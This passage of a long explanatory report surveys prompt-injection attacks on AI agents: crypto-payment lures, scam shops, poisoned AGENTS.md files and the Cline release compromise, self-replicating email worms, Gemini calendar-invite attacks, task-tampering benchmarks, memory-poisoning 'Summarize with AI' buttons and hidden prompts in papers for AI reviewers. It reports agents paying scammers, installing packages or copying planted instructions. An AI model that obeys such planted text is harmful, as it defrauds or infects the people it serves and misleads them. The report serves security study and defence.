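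The operator had ten code repositories on GitHub, each leading to a similar website. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* lists other pretexts for payment, including a small fee to settle a copyright dispute and another to download a market analysis. Amit Banker, a director of security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that the company suspected the operator had deliberately chosen sums between $1 and $5. A payment that small may not trigger a fraud alert, and it fits within the spending limit that a cautious owner gives an agent.

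To see whether the page worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it with each of the 26 models in a closed environment with no real money. Zscaler instructed the agent to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. It set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. The agent paid when running on four of the models: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the result counts models rather than attempts, it does not show how often agents in use would pay.

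Nobody has confirmed a loss from this campaign. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's report does not support its claim of losses.

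### Invoices with a message for the email assistant

The fake invoices of October 2026 combined both forms of fraud. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's 26 October report on them and describes attacks on agents through email as fairly new. According to Trent, the emails appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They presented an invoice in the name of a North American cybersecurity firm, offered a 10% discount that was about to expire, and included a made-up earlier exchange to suggest that the matter was already being handled.

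The text addressed to the email agent contained only an instruction to forward the message and its invoice, unchanged, to an address at the recipient's own company that looked like part of the accounts department. It did not include a payment request.

Many owners would readily let an assistant do something as minor as forwarding an email. But a clerk who receives an $88,000 invoice from the financial controller's mailbox has some reason to believe the controller has seen it. The attacker would deceive the agent in order to deceive the clerk, and the controller might still fall for the visible message.

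Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the planted text, some repeated it in their summary, and some recognised it and advised the user to report the message. Trent reports no case of an agent forwarding an invoice or a company paying one.

Emails like these were also unusual. An earlier report, Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, stated that almost all the prompt injections the company had been seeing were attempts to make AI security tools judge a malicious email harmless. Injection of that kind helps an ordinary fraud reach an ordinary inbox, where a person still has to believe it. (Sublime calls these attacks on filters "indirect" and attacks on agents "direct", which is not how most researchers use the words.)

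### What happens when researchers attack shopping agents

Real attacks have so far provided more evidence of criminals' goals than of their success rates. The best evidence of those rates comes from tests in which researchers control both the shop and the AI agent.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a working imitation of an online shop. They planted instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could write, such as in reviews and product information. Some of the 3,168 attacked runs used direct injection for comparison. The planted instructions achieved their aim in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

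Attacks on users, such as unwanted purchases and altered orders, succeeded about half the time and mostly left the user's own task intact. Someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle and receives one has little reason to check the bill for a second item. Attacks on sellers, such as cancelling orders or spoiling a competitor's reviews, succeeded more often. Some of these are closer to sabotage than to fraud, so the overall success rates measure how easily planted text can redirect a shopping agent, and only partly how easily it can cause financial loss.

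Other researchers have attacked Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. AP2 requires separate signed records of the user's intent, the contents of the cart, and the payment. A digital signature proves who approved a record and that nobody has altered it since. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) was an early attempt to attack AP2 through product descriptions, but it included only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

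*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested AP2 on a larger scale, assuming an honest user and a dishonest seller who controls the product description. The tests ran three attacks on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The first made the agent look up another customer's payment details in 90% of trials. In 56% of trials, the second produced a cart that did not match what the user had seen. The third used a single factual claim about stock or a product's lineage to move the agent from a cheaper item to a more expensive one, and it succeeded in 73.3% of trials.

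The factual claim worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, although it succeeded in only 1.2% of trials on one model from another company. A model can learn to refuse commands in a product description, but a shopping agent ought to consider a statement that an item is out of stock, and it would shop poorly if it ignored such statements. Like the false bill for oak, the claim contains no instruction, so it is not an abuse violation in the narrow sense.

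Wu and colleagues tested AI agents on scam websites designed to deceive people. They rebuilt 363 sites from reported cases, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and gave agents an ordinary task on each. A scam counted as successful if the agent took the last step, such as confirming a payment. The scams' success rate ranged from 11% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents completed at least 94% of their tasks on legitimate sites built in the same way, so those that resisted scams better were not simply refusing to buy things.

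The agents went ahead in 28% of scams that sought a payment, but in only 2% of those that sought passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One likely reason for the gap is that a request for a password is a familiar sign of fraud, whereas paying is a normal part of shopping.

When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly, the models identified 95% of the sites that had fooled them, so ignorance does not explain most of the failures. In 220 of the 492 successful scams, the agent noted a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord, which according to the site would not count toward the rent, and then paid it. Agents that raised a concern but continued usually cited the user's request, sometimes treating a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the scams'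 success rate by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it, while telling them that the payments were real and irreversible changed it by one point.

Rates in real shopping could be higher or lower than these. Wu and colleagues made sure that every site showed a warning sign before the final step, adding one to about half of them, but a fake shop outside the test may look normal until the goods fail to arrive. Several of the models tested were also their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No human shoppers took the test, so the results don't show whether an agent is easier to cheat than its owner.

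### Who bears the loss

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant is allowed to make payments and uses her firm's valid credentials to send $2,000 to a fraudster. If nobody can recover the money, her firm, the bank, the company that supplied the assistant, or some combination of them must bear the loss. Ruth will point out that she never wanted the payment, and the bank will reply that it received a proper order from a customer's account.

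AP2's signatures help the bank more than the customer. They prove that a payment was authorised and that nobody tampered with it, but they don't show whether the agent chose what the user wanted. In tests by Louck and colleagues, when a false claim steered the agent to the more expensive item, the cart still matched the seller's listing and passed every check. Mastercard's related system, Verifiable Intent, produces proof of what a customer authorised. Louck and colleagues describe it as useful for settling disputes afterwards, since it cannot prevent the payment.

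Such proof is most useful if the customer's wishes were specific. A record that Ruth asked for oak boards from a named merchant for less than $400 would show that a $2,000 payment to a stranger exceeded her instructions. If she had asked for "whatever we need for the Miller job", the record would show very little. AP2 allows limits on the amount and the recipient, and its security document relies on them because it describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents left these limits empty, so a developer who started from that sample would inherit the gap.

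Existing payment rules were not written for disputes over payments made by AI agents. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, protects consumers against transfers that someone else starts without actual authority. It generally excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the means of access. That distinction works well enough when a thief uses a stolen card or a relative misuses a card they were given. With an agent, a bank could argue that the customer gave it access on purpose, and the customer could answer that permission to shop did not include permission to pay a criminal. Ruth's firm could not use this argument under Regulation E, which covers only consumers, and would have to start with its contract with the bank.

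The case is simpler when a company's own customer deceives its application. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) measured how often users could get customer-service agents to grant them benefits they were not due. The attempts succeeded about 56% of the time with airline support, 28% with hotel front desks, and 13% to 17% with bank, car-dealer and shopping agents. This is misuse, like the refund from the shop's chatbot, and the company that gave its agent the power to grant such benefits bears the loss.

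### Compared with ordinary fraud

Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that online fraud cost victims $442 billion in one year. By contrast, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported a handful of documented victims of prompt injection, for any purpose, not only fraud, as of May. The October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved a hijacked AI tool, but also months of other preparation.

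Criminals have little need to target AI agents while people remain such good targets. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the senders posed as chief executives and asked staff in accounts departments for a bank payment of nearly $50,000. The emails showed signs that the criminals had used generative AI to write the template. One successful request would have earned as much as about 16,000 payments of the $3 licence fee that Zscaler found.

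Fraud against AI agents could grow quickly. An ordinary fraudster has to persuade each victim separately, but thousands of customers may use agents built on the same model, and a text that deceives one agent has a fair chance of deceiving the others. A shared model also helps defenders, because the company that makes it can correct it for every customer at once.

Agents also leave less time for second thoughts. In an office, a $50,000 invoice may wait over a weekend, and someone may mention it to the chief executive before it is paid. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents that fell for a scam typically took the final step two actions after the main warning sign appeared. Only 13 of these 492 agents opened a page of terms, reviews or contact details before that step. Requiring a person to approve each payment would restore some of the delay.

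The chance of getting money back depends mainly on how it was sent. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer if it acts before the fraudster moves the money on. Normally, no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. The false documentation page described by Zscaler accepted both cards and cryptocurrency, so the owner's chance of recovering the money could depend on which method the deceived agent used.

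Recovering the money also depends on someone noticing the fraud. A controller who approved a false invoice will remember it when the real supplier calls. But if an agent paid $3 for a licence during a coding job, its owner may see the charge only as one line on a monthly statement, under a name that looks like a software product.

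## Malware spread by AI applications

Malware, or harmful software, may leave no trace that a computer's owner would notice, whereas a fraudulent charge at least appears on an account statement. Malware can also keep stealing long after the attack that delivered it.

AI applications can spread malware in three ways. Ruth's assistant might recommend a download that infects her computer. An agent with permission to run software might install the malware itself. A message might also travel from one assistant to the next because each assistant that reads it sends it on, so that the text behaves like malware although it contains no software. (Asking a chatbot to write a virus is misuse, a separate problem.)

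### Harmful links in Bing Chat's answers

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used the setup from the gift card offer to test harmful links on Bing Chat. This time the chatbot's goal was to get the user to follow a link. In a real attack, the link would lead to a page that installs malware on the user's computer, sometimes as soon as the page opens.

In one version, Greshake and colleagues let Bing Chat choose how to persuade users, and it described the link as an urgent security update for Microsoft's Edge browser. In another, the chatbot offered the link as further reading within an ordinary answer. The researchers thought the second version was arguably more dangerous because Bing Chat's legitimate answers also contained links. They did not measure how many users would have been deceived.

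The persuasion was much the same as in the gift card test, but the payload was malware. A fraudster who tricks a user into typing a password gets only that password, while malware stays on the machine and can collect later ones too. Correcting the chatbot does not clean a computer that is already infected. The attacker usually needs the user to make one more mistake, because current operating systems ask before they run a program from the internet. A coding agent may run the program without asking the user, since running software is one of its functions.

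### Coding agents that install software

A coding agent writes and changes programs for a developer and runs commands on the developer's computer. It often installs packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in registries such as npm, so it routinely downloads and runs strangers' software.

Greshake and colleagues tested planted instructions on GitHub Copilot in 2023, when it only suggested lines of code. The attack was possible but much less effective in larger programs. Copilot and its competitors can now also take actions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 incidents and studies of attacks on AI applications. Of the 21 from 2025 or January 2026, seven concerned coding assistants, which attract attackers because they can run code and reach valuable credentials. In one demonstration, the security company Trail of Bits got Copilot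 to add a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, that passed human code review.

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers explain to coding agents how to build and test the program. Agents read this file when they start work and follow its instructions. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attacker who exploited this behavior. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its product had stopped a customer's agent from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

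Nobody knew how the file got there. A website is a plausible source, because a web page can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything, but Forever could not confirm this.

The company then tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It ran Codex in an isolated virtual machine with the attacker's own file and the real package. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. The headline figure for Claude Code in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) is about half. These rates are a poor guide to which product is safer, because the attacker had written the file for Codex and only the Codex test used the real package.

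About half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that the company's article is also an advertisement. Firms that pay to monitor their AI agents also probably use them more than most firms do. The blocked installation is stronger evidence than the percentages, because it shows that somebody outside a laboratory had written a working file of this kind.

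Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. The agent is indeed working as intended, which makes this case different from the newsletter in Ruth's inbox. An assistant that obeys a newsletter treats information as an instruction. Codex took its instructions from AGENTS.md, which is a proper place for them, but the wrong person had written them. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could therefore fail here. The companies could still do something, such as making an agent ask its user before following an unfamiliar instruction file in a folder that websites can write to.

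Developers also give agents text that clearly comes from strangers, such as bug reports, called issues, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, describes a test of this by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who turned six issues from two real projects into 696 malicious variants. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time. Because all the variants come from six originals, this rate is better evidence about those six situations than about bug reports in general.

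### The altered release of Cline

In February 2026, an attack through an AI agent put unwanted software on other people's computers. It began with Cline, an open-source coding assistant whose makers had recently celebrated five million installations. On 21 December 2025, they had assigned an agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent that read it could run commands.

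In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Khan (2026) describes discovering that an instruction planted in an issue could give an attacker a route to the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. Khan reported this on 1 January, got no answer to that or to several later messages, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every old token (a token is a password that one program uses with another), but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported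 that the company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

Cline has confirmed the unauthorised release, but the evidence for how the attacker got the token is less direct. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a specific issue whose title contained a planted instruction. Khan presumes whoever published the release exploited the weakness described in *Clinejection*, and calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

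The damage was smaller than some headlines suggested. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a title that counts each download as a machine, but one developer can download a package twice, and automated systems download packages too. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, judged the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Whether OpenClaw counts as malware here depends on whether malware must be harmful in itself or only unwelcome. Anyone who could add OpenClaw to the release could also have added a program that steals passwords.

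Only Cline's own agent followed a planted instruction in this case. The developers who installed the altered version were victims of an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product before its users receive it. AI made the first step easier, and the later steps relied on known weaknesses and an unrevoked token.

### Messages that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone deciding to pass it on. Greshake and colleagues built a simulated email assistant to show that a prompt could spread in a similar way. The assistant could read and send email and look up addresses, but it used only data the researchers had prepared and had no connection to real accounts. When it read a message containing a planted instruction, it checked its user's address book and forwarded the message. If a recipient had a similar assistant,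 that assistant could have forwarded the message again.

If the timber merchant's newsletter worked like this, Ruth's assistant would send it to her customers from her address when she asked her Monday question. The customers' assistants would read it when the customers asked similar questions, and the merchant would need to send only the first copy.

Morris II, a 2024 study named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, used more realistic mail. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits the study to Cohen and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when they drafted new ones, so a planted message could sit in a mailbox until a later task retrieved it. The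 assistant might then write an email containing a copy of the planted instructions and private details from its user's mail. In one configuration, about one in five messages the assistants generated compromised another assistant.

A rough calculation shows what that rate could mean. Suppose an infected assistant writes to m new people before somebody cleans it up. Let v be the share of those people who have a vulnerable assistant, and p the chance that a message infects one. The average number of new infections is then

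m × p × v

and the outbreak grows if this is more than 1 and dies out if it is less. Take p as one in five and m as 20. If every recipient has a vulnerable assistant, each infection leads to four more. If only one recipient in ten has one, the average is 0.4 and the worm soon disappears. How many people use similar assistants matters as much as how well the message works.

Later researchers moved from email to groups of agents. Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that a planted instruction could pass between cooperating agents that communicate directly. In *AgentWorm* (2026), researchers from Peking University and four other institutions attacked a widely used framework for building agents, in a controlled setting with five different models. A single message was enough to start the infection, which survived restarts and spread to each new agent that the infected one met. None of the public configurations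 they examined had enabled the controls that could have stopped it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extended the spread to agents built on different frameworks, with no human action at any point. In the email studies, a person usually still had to ask the assistant for something.

OpenAI found the same weakness in its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in September that planted instructions had made agents copy those instructions into emails and files in simulated environments. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) adds that the affected models were versions of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training, found the attacks while OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. OpenAI had given GPT-Red the goal of making prompts that copy themselves, so the result shows that a capable attacker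 can find such prompts but doesn't show that they arise by accident. The company now trains its models against them.

OpenAI had seen no sign of these attacks outside its training environments. *Compositional Threat Analysis* likewise treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email. In August 2026 the security writer Daniel Miessler still described a large outbreak as a future event. He wrote in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers may already be collecting addresses and waiting until most people have AI reading their mail. That wider use of AI would raise v in the calculation above.

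*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, a program that broke into one machine after another in a sealed test network, using a language model to work out how to attack each one. The attacker supplies the model, so the worm doesn't need to hijack other people's AI assistants, unlike Morris II, which is text that makes those assistants spread it.

### Calendar invitations sent to Gemini

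In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini, an assistant the public was already using. They tested it on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini about meetings or messages.

Gemini then misused whatever it had access to. It deleted a calendar event, switched on a boiler, opened a flat's windows, and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. It also made an Android phone open a web page and begin downloading a file. The download comes closest to malware in the everyday sense, although downloading a file does not by itself run it.

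Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios but did not run all of them. They took one, in which false information enters Gemini's long-term memory, from someone else's earlier work. They inferred the worm scenario from another result. They had shown that a planted email could make Gemini leak details of the user's mail, and they reasoned that the same attack could collect contacts' addresses, which the attacker's server could then email. Unlike Morris II, this worm would depend on a server that Google or the police might shut down.

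The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. The rating combines the harm an attack could do with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as equipment, skill and preparation time. By their criteria, most of the attacks average about 2.5 for likelihood, just over the 2.4 threshold for "very likely", because the attacker needs only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills and the victim's email address. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be to attempt, not how often it would succeed.

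After learning of the findings in February 2025, Google added more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter link handling, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they recommended would lower every risk to medium or less by making the attacks "unlikely". With those defences, the six scores average about 1.17 and the cut-off is 1.2, so one extra point on any score would make the attacks "moderately likely". In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier (2025) praised the research but argued that nobody can block prompt injections as a class, because there are infinitely many of them.

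### Can a prompt be malware?

Nassi and colleagues call these prompts "promptware". Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi and Schneier, define promptware as a family of prompts engineered to behave like malware. The name is open to doubt because a prompt contains no machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. A prompt in a mailbox is as harmless as any other text until a model reads it, and the model may then ignore it.

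Older kinds of malware had the same limitations, so the absence of machine code is a weak objection to calling prompts malware. A script is a program in readable text that needs another program, called an interpreter, to run it. A macro is a small script inside a document. In 1999 the Melissa virus, a macro in a Word file, emailed itself to the first 50 entries in each victim's address book. It was useless without Word, but security companies still treated it as malware. Brodt and colleagues similarly compare prompts to malicious scripts, since in both cases an application carries out the text with the application's permissions.

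Malicious prompts are less reliable than macros. A macro does the same thing every time in the same version of Word, while the prompts in these tests worked anywhere from one time in five to more than nine in ten. A company can also make a prompt harmless by retraining its model, even if the prompt's text stays the same. But unreliable prompts still count as malware, because a worm that fails four times in five can spread widely if it gets enough chances.

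The comparison does mislead about remedies, because a language model has no equivalent of the setting that disables macros in Word. Word keeps macros separate from a document's text, so an office can turn them off and still read documents.

"Promptware" is also a very broad term. Brodt and colleagues apply it to the case of Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, which a user persuaded to hand over $47,000 in 2024. The user carried out the attack manually, and the messages neither spread nor remained in the system, so calling them malware adds little to describing them as a successful trick.

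The term "malware" fits a planted instruction better when the instruction keeps working after the attacker has left, since software that persisted this way on a laptop would clearly count as malware. Besides an email worm, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated assistant that had long-term memory. A planted instruction made the assistant save part of the attack in that memory. After a restart, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then retrieved the saved text, and the attacker regained control.

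### What happens after an infection

Developers' computers are unusually valuable targets for malware that arrives through a coding agent, because they hold source code and credentials for employers' systems. The tools developers install also often run with all of the developer's permissions. Forever's researchers found that an attacker could also use a planted instruction file to obtain the agent's login token, and then take over the account without installing anything.

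Brodt and colleagues note that malicious code, once running, can begin a conventional attack without further prompts. Correcting a hijacked agent therefore still leaves the developer's computer infected, unless the agent was running in isolation from the rest of the machine.

The infection can then reach people who have never used a coding agent. Ruth writes no software, but her accounting program probably contains packages by developers she has never heard of. If one of those developers can publish updates, as Cline's makers could, whoever controls that developer's credentials can send malware to every customer at once.

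A self-spreading prompt would leave no program for Ruth's antivirus software to delete. The text could remain in her inbox, her sent mail and perhaps her assistant's memory. If she missed a copy, a later question could bring it back into the assistant's context and start the process again. She would also have to warn everyone who had received it from her address, preferably by telephone.

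## Manipulation of what AI applications tell people

Fraud and malware usually add a side task to an assistant's work, such as requesting a payment, inserting a link or forwarding a message, which leaves evidence the user could find later. Manipulation instead corrupts the primary task. Suppose a user asks which of three timber merchants has made the best offer, and one of the quotations contains an instruction to prefer that merchant. If the assistant obeys, the user gets a recommendation that has the usual length and tone but names the wrong merchant.

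A user who asks an assistant to compare three quotations has little reason to doubt a manipulated recommendation, because she received what she asked for. To find the fault, she would have to read all three quotations herself, which is the work she gave the assistant. A bank can check a payment against a limit, but checking a recommendation requires already knowing which offer is best. Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to be greatest where users would struggle to verify the answer, as with a long document or one in a foreign language.

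### Four forms of manipulation in Bing Chat

A false summary misreports a source, for instance by telling a user that a contract has no cancellation fee when it has one. A biased answer favours one side through its tone or choice of facts, even if each statement in it is true. An application can also hide a source the user would want to see, such as a customer's complaint. Undisclosed promotion presents an advertisement as the application's own advice.

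Greshake and colleagues tried all four on Bing Chat in 2023, again using pages on their own computer. For the false summary, they told the chatbot to misreport its search results without specifying the errors. In a related test, they chose the falsehood, and Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. It also misreported an article that it summarised correctly without the planted text. Some of what it wrote was true, which made the false part harder to spot.

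The text planted to bias the chatbot's answers described a person with conservative or liberal views and instructed the chatbot to agree with that person. The chatbot's answers then leaned the same way on many political subjects.

The hidden source was the *New York Times*. When the researchers asked for American headlines, Bing Chat listed the newspaper among its links but left it out of the summary. When they asked about the newspaper directly, it said the newspaper was known for misinformation. They then asked for evidence, and it searched for some. In one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, as though this proved a loss of credibility. People naturally test a doubtful answer by asking a follow-up question, but here that produced more manipulation.

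In the fourth test, the chatbot produced an advertisement without disclosing that it was one. Microsoft was already exploring advertisements in Bing Chat's answers. Those would come from Microsoft itself, but anyone with a web page could try to plant an undisclosed one.

Greshake and colleagues reported examples without success rates, on a product that has since changed, and noted that some of the false answers were too blatant to believe. Many users also know about Einstein's prize, which the researchers chose because it was harmless. The test therefore shows that the chatbot would repeat a falsehood, but not that anyone would believe it.

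### A benchmark of attacks that alter the task

Most later tests of prompt injection planted instructions to do something other than the user's task, such as leaking a file. In November 2026, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, who work or worked at Amazon, published *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark for what they call task tampering. In this kind of attack, the agent keeps working on the user's request but gets part of it wrong in the attacker's favour.

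The 90 cases are set in three simulated workplaces. In 28, a company's assistant handles email, documents and calendars. In 31, an agent helps maintain an open-source software project, and in the other 31, an agent settles disputes between buyers and sellers on an online marketplace. The attackers are ordinary participants, such as a supplier or a buyer, and can write only where such people normally write. Each case has a right answer because the user's request either settles the disputed point or identifies the record that does.

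In one case, a buyer is due a refund of $899.99 but wants $1,074.99. The order record shows the correct sum, and the buyer's evidence contains the planted text. Zhang and colleagues kept the task, attacker and harmful result the same, and changed only the reason the text gave for paying more. The table shows how often each type of reason worked across all the cases where it made sense, averaged over five models. The last column gives the rates when a filter tried to remove planted text before the agent read it.

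| What the planted text misrepresents | In the refund case | Success, no defence | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | It tells the agent to pay the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | It invents a policy on repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | It predicts trouble if the agent pays less | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available choices | It claims the system cannot pay less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
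| The meaning of the evidence | It claims the recorded sum is incomplete | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | It gives a false authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Each model was tested on 1,343 attacks of these types and 90 that combined several reasons. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average. The rate was 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.9% for GLM-5, 17.4% for Kimi K2.5, 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. The combined attacks succeeded slightly more often than most single-reason ones, at 21.8%.

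Zhang and colleagues did not run attacks that openly replaced the task, so the benchmark doesn't allow a direct comparison of the two. The nearest substitute is the first row, where the text orders the result the attacker wants. Without a defence, the other rows differ little from it. Only invented rules did clearly better, by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4). The intervals for the other four differences include zero.

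The gap was much larger with the filter, which removed most of the explicit commands but far fewer of the false facts, because these look like the ordinary contents of a dispute. Limiting the agent's tools barely helped either. One such defence left the average attack success rate at 15.4%, because an agent that pays too large a refund is using the tool its task requires.

The models were also less suspicious of false facts. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack, they were most likely to identify it as manipulation if it was an open order, and least likely if it misstated the facts or the meaning of the evidence. In another case, the buyer of a used camera had measured about 8 frames a second, although the listing promised 20. The seller's planted order to refuse a refund failed on all five models, but an invented report from a Canon service centre worked on three. This is a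 single example, and the attacks in the camera case succeeded in only 8 of 60 runs overall.

The 17% average is not an estimate of how often such attacks work in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues arranged every case so that the agent would read the planted text while making the targeted decision. A real attacker cannot count on that. The five models were also not the newest available. The harm was in text the agent wrote for people to read in only 38 of the 90 cases. In the other 52, it was in an action or a setting, such as a refund or an access level.

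### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

The best-documented real attempts at manipulation are promotional. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to influence their readers' assistants. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a prompt the company had written. The prompt contained the summary request the reader expected, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

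Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies included health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. All of them were real businesses. Some had probably not thought of this as an attack, since free tools for adding the buttons were on offer as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means adjusting a website so that search engines rank it higher.)

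The reader clicks the button, but the company wrote the request and disguised its purpose, so this is an abuse violation under the test of who wrote the text. Because the assistant stores the request in its memory, the request can affect answers for longer than a planted web page can. Ruth might click a summary button on a supplier's blog in March and ask for a list of good suppliers in May, after she has forgotten the blog. Microsoft also noted that many of these sites carry public comments. An assistant that remembers a site as trustworthy may treat the comments there as trustworthy too.

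Microsoft counted attempts at manipulation, not cases in which an assistant gave biased advice. The effect varied between products and over time, and the company could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot. Microsoft's most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier after clicking such a button, is hypothetical.

### Research papers with instructions for AI reviewers

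Journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers have a chatbot do it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified concealed instructions for such a chatbot in 18 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Ten of the papers asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three dictated most of the review, including the trivial weaknesses it should mention.

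Lin found none on four similar websites, but treats 18 as a minimum. An author needs the instruction only during review and can delete it before posting a public copy.

Evidence that these instructions worked is mixed. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested instructions found in the real papers and could not show any benefit. The model included weaknesses despite being told to leave them out, and its review would have been very positive even without the instructions. In Lin's own tests, the instructions had no effect when the reviewer had asked the model for criticism. The result therefore depends partly on the reviewer's wording, which the author cannot control.

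One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because any odd request would be enough to reveal that a reviewer had used a chatbot. The requests in all 18 papers were for something that would benefit their authors.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, detected reviews written with AI in 2026. They planted an instruction in every submitted paper telling AI models to include two particular phrases in the review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by chance. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They found 795 violating reviews by 506 people, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders.

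The Transmitter reports that another conference, NeurIPS, also planted prompts, and that a researcher named Atito called them a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. The prompts are indirect prompt injections, since the organisers wrote them to redirect other people's chatbots. But they are hard to call manipulation, because the phrases did not change the verdict on any paper and the organisers had authority over how people reviewed.

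The ICML figures are also some of the best evidence that a model can follow planted text while doing its main task without the user noticing. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Hundreds of machine learning researchers then submitted reviews containing two stray phrases. Agarwal and colleagues think the trap caught only the most careless reviewers, who had copied the chatbot's text directly. Even so, the effect of an instruction to be slightly kinder to the paper would have been harder to spot than two unrelated phrases.

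### Job applications addressed to the software

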